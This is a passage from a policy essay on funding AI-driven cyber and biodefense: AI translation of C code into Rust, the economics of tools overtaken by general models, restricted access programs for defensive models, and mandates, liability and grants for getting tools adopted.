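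Labor costs caused much of the delay. Translating even a moderately sized C program into Rust typically takes experts several person-years, and few programmers have the skill. Wallach cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines, or $1,000 a line. IFP's plan budgets $1 a line. The two figures may not cover the same work, but a reduction close to that size would require AI to do almost all the translation. IFP thinks AI already translates code so quickly that human review takes longer.

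The difference between $1 and $1,000 a line matters to small projects. In February 2026, Craig Newmark Philanthropies gave $100,000 to the nonprofit behind Prossimo, which works on memory-safe software (Weber-Mendez and Gran, 2026, *Four Years of Momentum*). It was the fourth consecutive year of support, which had helped Prossimo move from research to deployments. The grant would pay for 100,000 lines of new code at the lower price and 100 lines at the higher one.

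Even if AI could translate C code into Rust cheaply, getting the new code adopted would still take time. A volunteer who has maintained a C library for 20 years may not know Rust and may refuse to take over code that someone else's AI wrote. Engineers have to show that the new version behaves like the old one, including in cases that nobody thought to test. Hospitals and utilities then have to install it, and many keep outdated software because they fear an update will break something. IFP would therefore spend part of its budget on helping maintainers and persuading major users to switch.

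### Tools that the next model overtakes

A company may decide not to build a specialized tool if it expects a general model to do the job just as well soon. Suppose a tool costs $6 million to develop and earns $500,000 a month, so the company needs 12 months to recover its money. If a new general model matches the tool after eight months and customers leave, the company loses $2 million.

The tool might still be worth having. If it also prevents $1.5 million of harm a month to people who pay nothing for it, those eight months are worth $12 million to them, twice what the tool cost. A government or a charity could reasonably pay for it, even knowing it would soon be obsolete. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt reason similarly and add that such work can have lasting benefits, such as producing training data sooner. But they recommend postponing some jobs until better AI can do them cheaply.

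ARIA acted on the same expectation when it stopped funding specialized AI, and IFP advises against elaborate software built around the weaknesses of current models. Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* describes a tool that follows this advice. A general language model does the main translation from C into safe Rust, because no universal conventional translator exists yet. Intel deliberately kept the rest of the system simple. This kind of design lets developers switch to a better language model when one arrives and keep their tests.

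Funders can also pay for things that remain useful whichever AI model becomes dominant. A library rewritten in Rust keeps its protection after the model that translated it is obsolete, and good data also stays useful. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million in OpenAI Foundation grants for scientific datasets. Mahajan and Trefethen reasoned that some valuable datasets may never exist because no single institution has enough incentive or capacity to fund them.

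### Who gets the strongest defensive models

AI companies decide who may use their strongest defensive models. OpenAI's Daybreak program has two levels. Blue gives verified defenders the company's mainline models for common security work, while Red gives approved organizations specialized models for more sensitive work, such as confirming that an attack would succeed. By September 2026, about 2,000 organizations and workspaces had approval. That month OpenAI promised every verified government body access to Blue at half price, but Red remained available only on request and at full price.

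A small hospital that applies for OpenAI's Daybreak credits has no guarantee of funding or access, according to *Apply for Daybreak access credits*. OpenAI also restricts its biological models. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, from May 2026, it offers GPT-Rosalind to vetted developers and US government partners. Anthropic chose who could join Project Glasswing, and the participants include open-source maintainers, according to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*.

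The companies have a good reason for these limits, since attackers can also use a model that finds security flaws. But their decisions also determine which defenders get access first. OpenAI is starting with subsidized access for American organizations and plans to add partner countries later, so a utility elsewhere may face the same attackers without this help.

That head start may be short. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that, by most assessments, China will match the leading cyber models in slightly less than a year, if it hasn't already. A hospital that needs four months to get approval and train its staff would use up at least a third of that time.

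Some narrow tools, such as a Rust compiler or an air filter, give an attacker no new way to do harm, so their makers can sell them to anyone. Few tools are that harmless. A fuzzer, for example, can help attackers as well as defenders.

### Proposals to get tools into use

Governments can require organizations to use a tool. The American rule on screening DNA orders does this for federally funded researchers, but it is too new for anyone to measure the results. Mandates also need funding. If a law gave hospitals 30 days to install every critical update, a hospital with one administrator might be unable to comply. IFP suggests a milder measure for software: government purchasing rules that favor memory-safe products, which would give suppliers a reason to switch.

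Liability would make companies pay for more of the harm their software causes. Android is indirect evidence for this approach, because Google invested in safer code when its own product was at risk. But courts can't recover billions of dollars from a volunteer who maintains code, and the volunteer might stop maintaining it if threatened with a lawsuit. The law would instead have to hold the companies that profit from the code responsible.

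Guaranteed funding could attract companies that ignore customers with little money. Patchlight's $1 billion in grants is meant to show developers of tools for hospitals and utilities that money is available before they start. The grants resemble an advance purchase, in which a government promises to buy a product that meets a set standard. With an advance purchase, the government pays only for a tool that works, but a grant also helps small teams that can't afford to develop one first. IFP hopes private investors would follow but hasn't tested whether they would.

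Public agencies can also pay for the work directly. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge is the best evidence that this can produce useful tools, since its teams went on to find flaws in real software. Small organizations need more help to adopt such tools. OpenAI is working with MS-ISAC, which supports the cyber defenders of American state and local governments, to give a first group of public agencies and water systems model access, training and hands-on assistance. After recent attacks on water systems, OpenAI also offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits and technical help. OpenAI says that state and utility staff used this help to develop and test repairs without interrupting the water supply.

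Even with public money, defenders who want the strongest models need the cooperation of the companies that make them. IFP proposes that the government obtain early access to these models for the maintainers of important open-source code, and suggests offering the companies faster approval for new data centers in return. Faster approval would also help the companies build more general AI.
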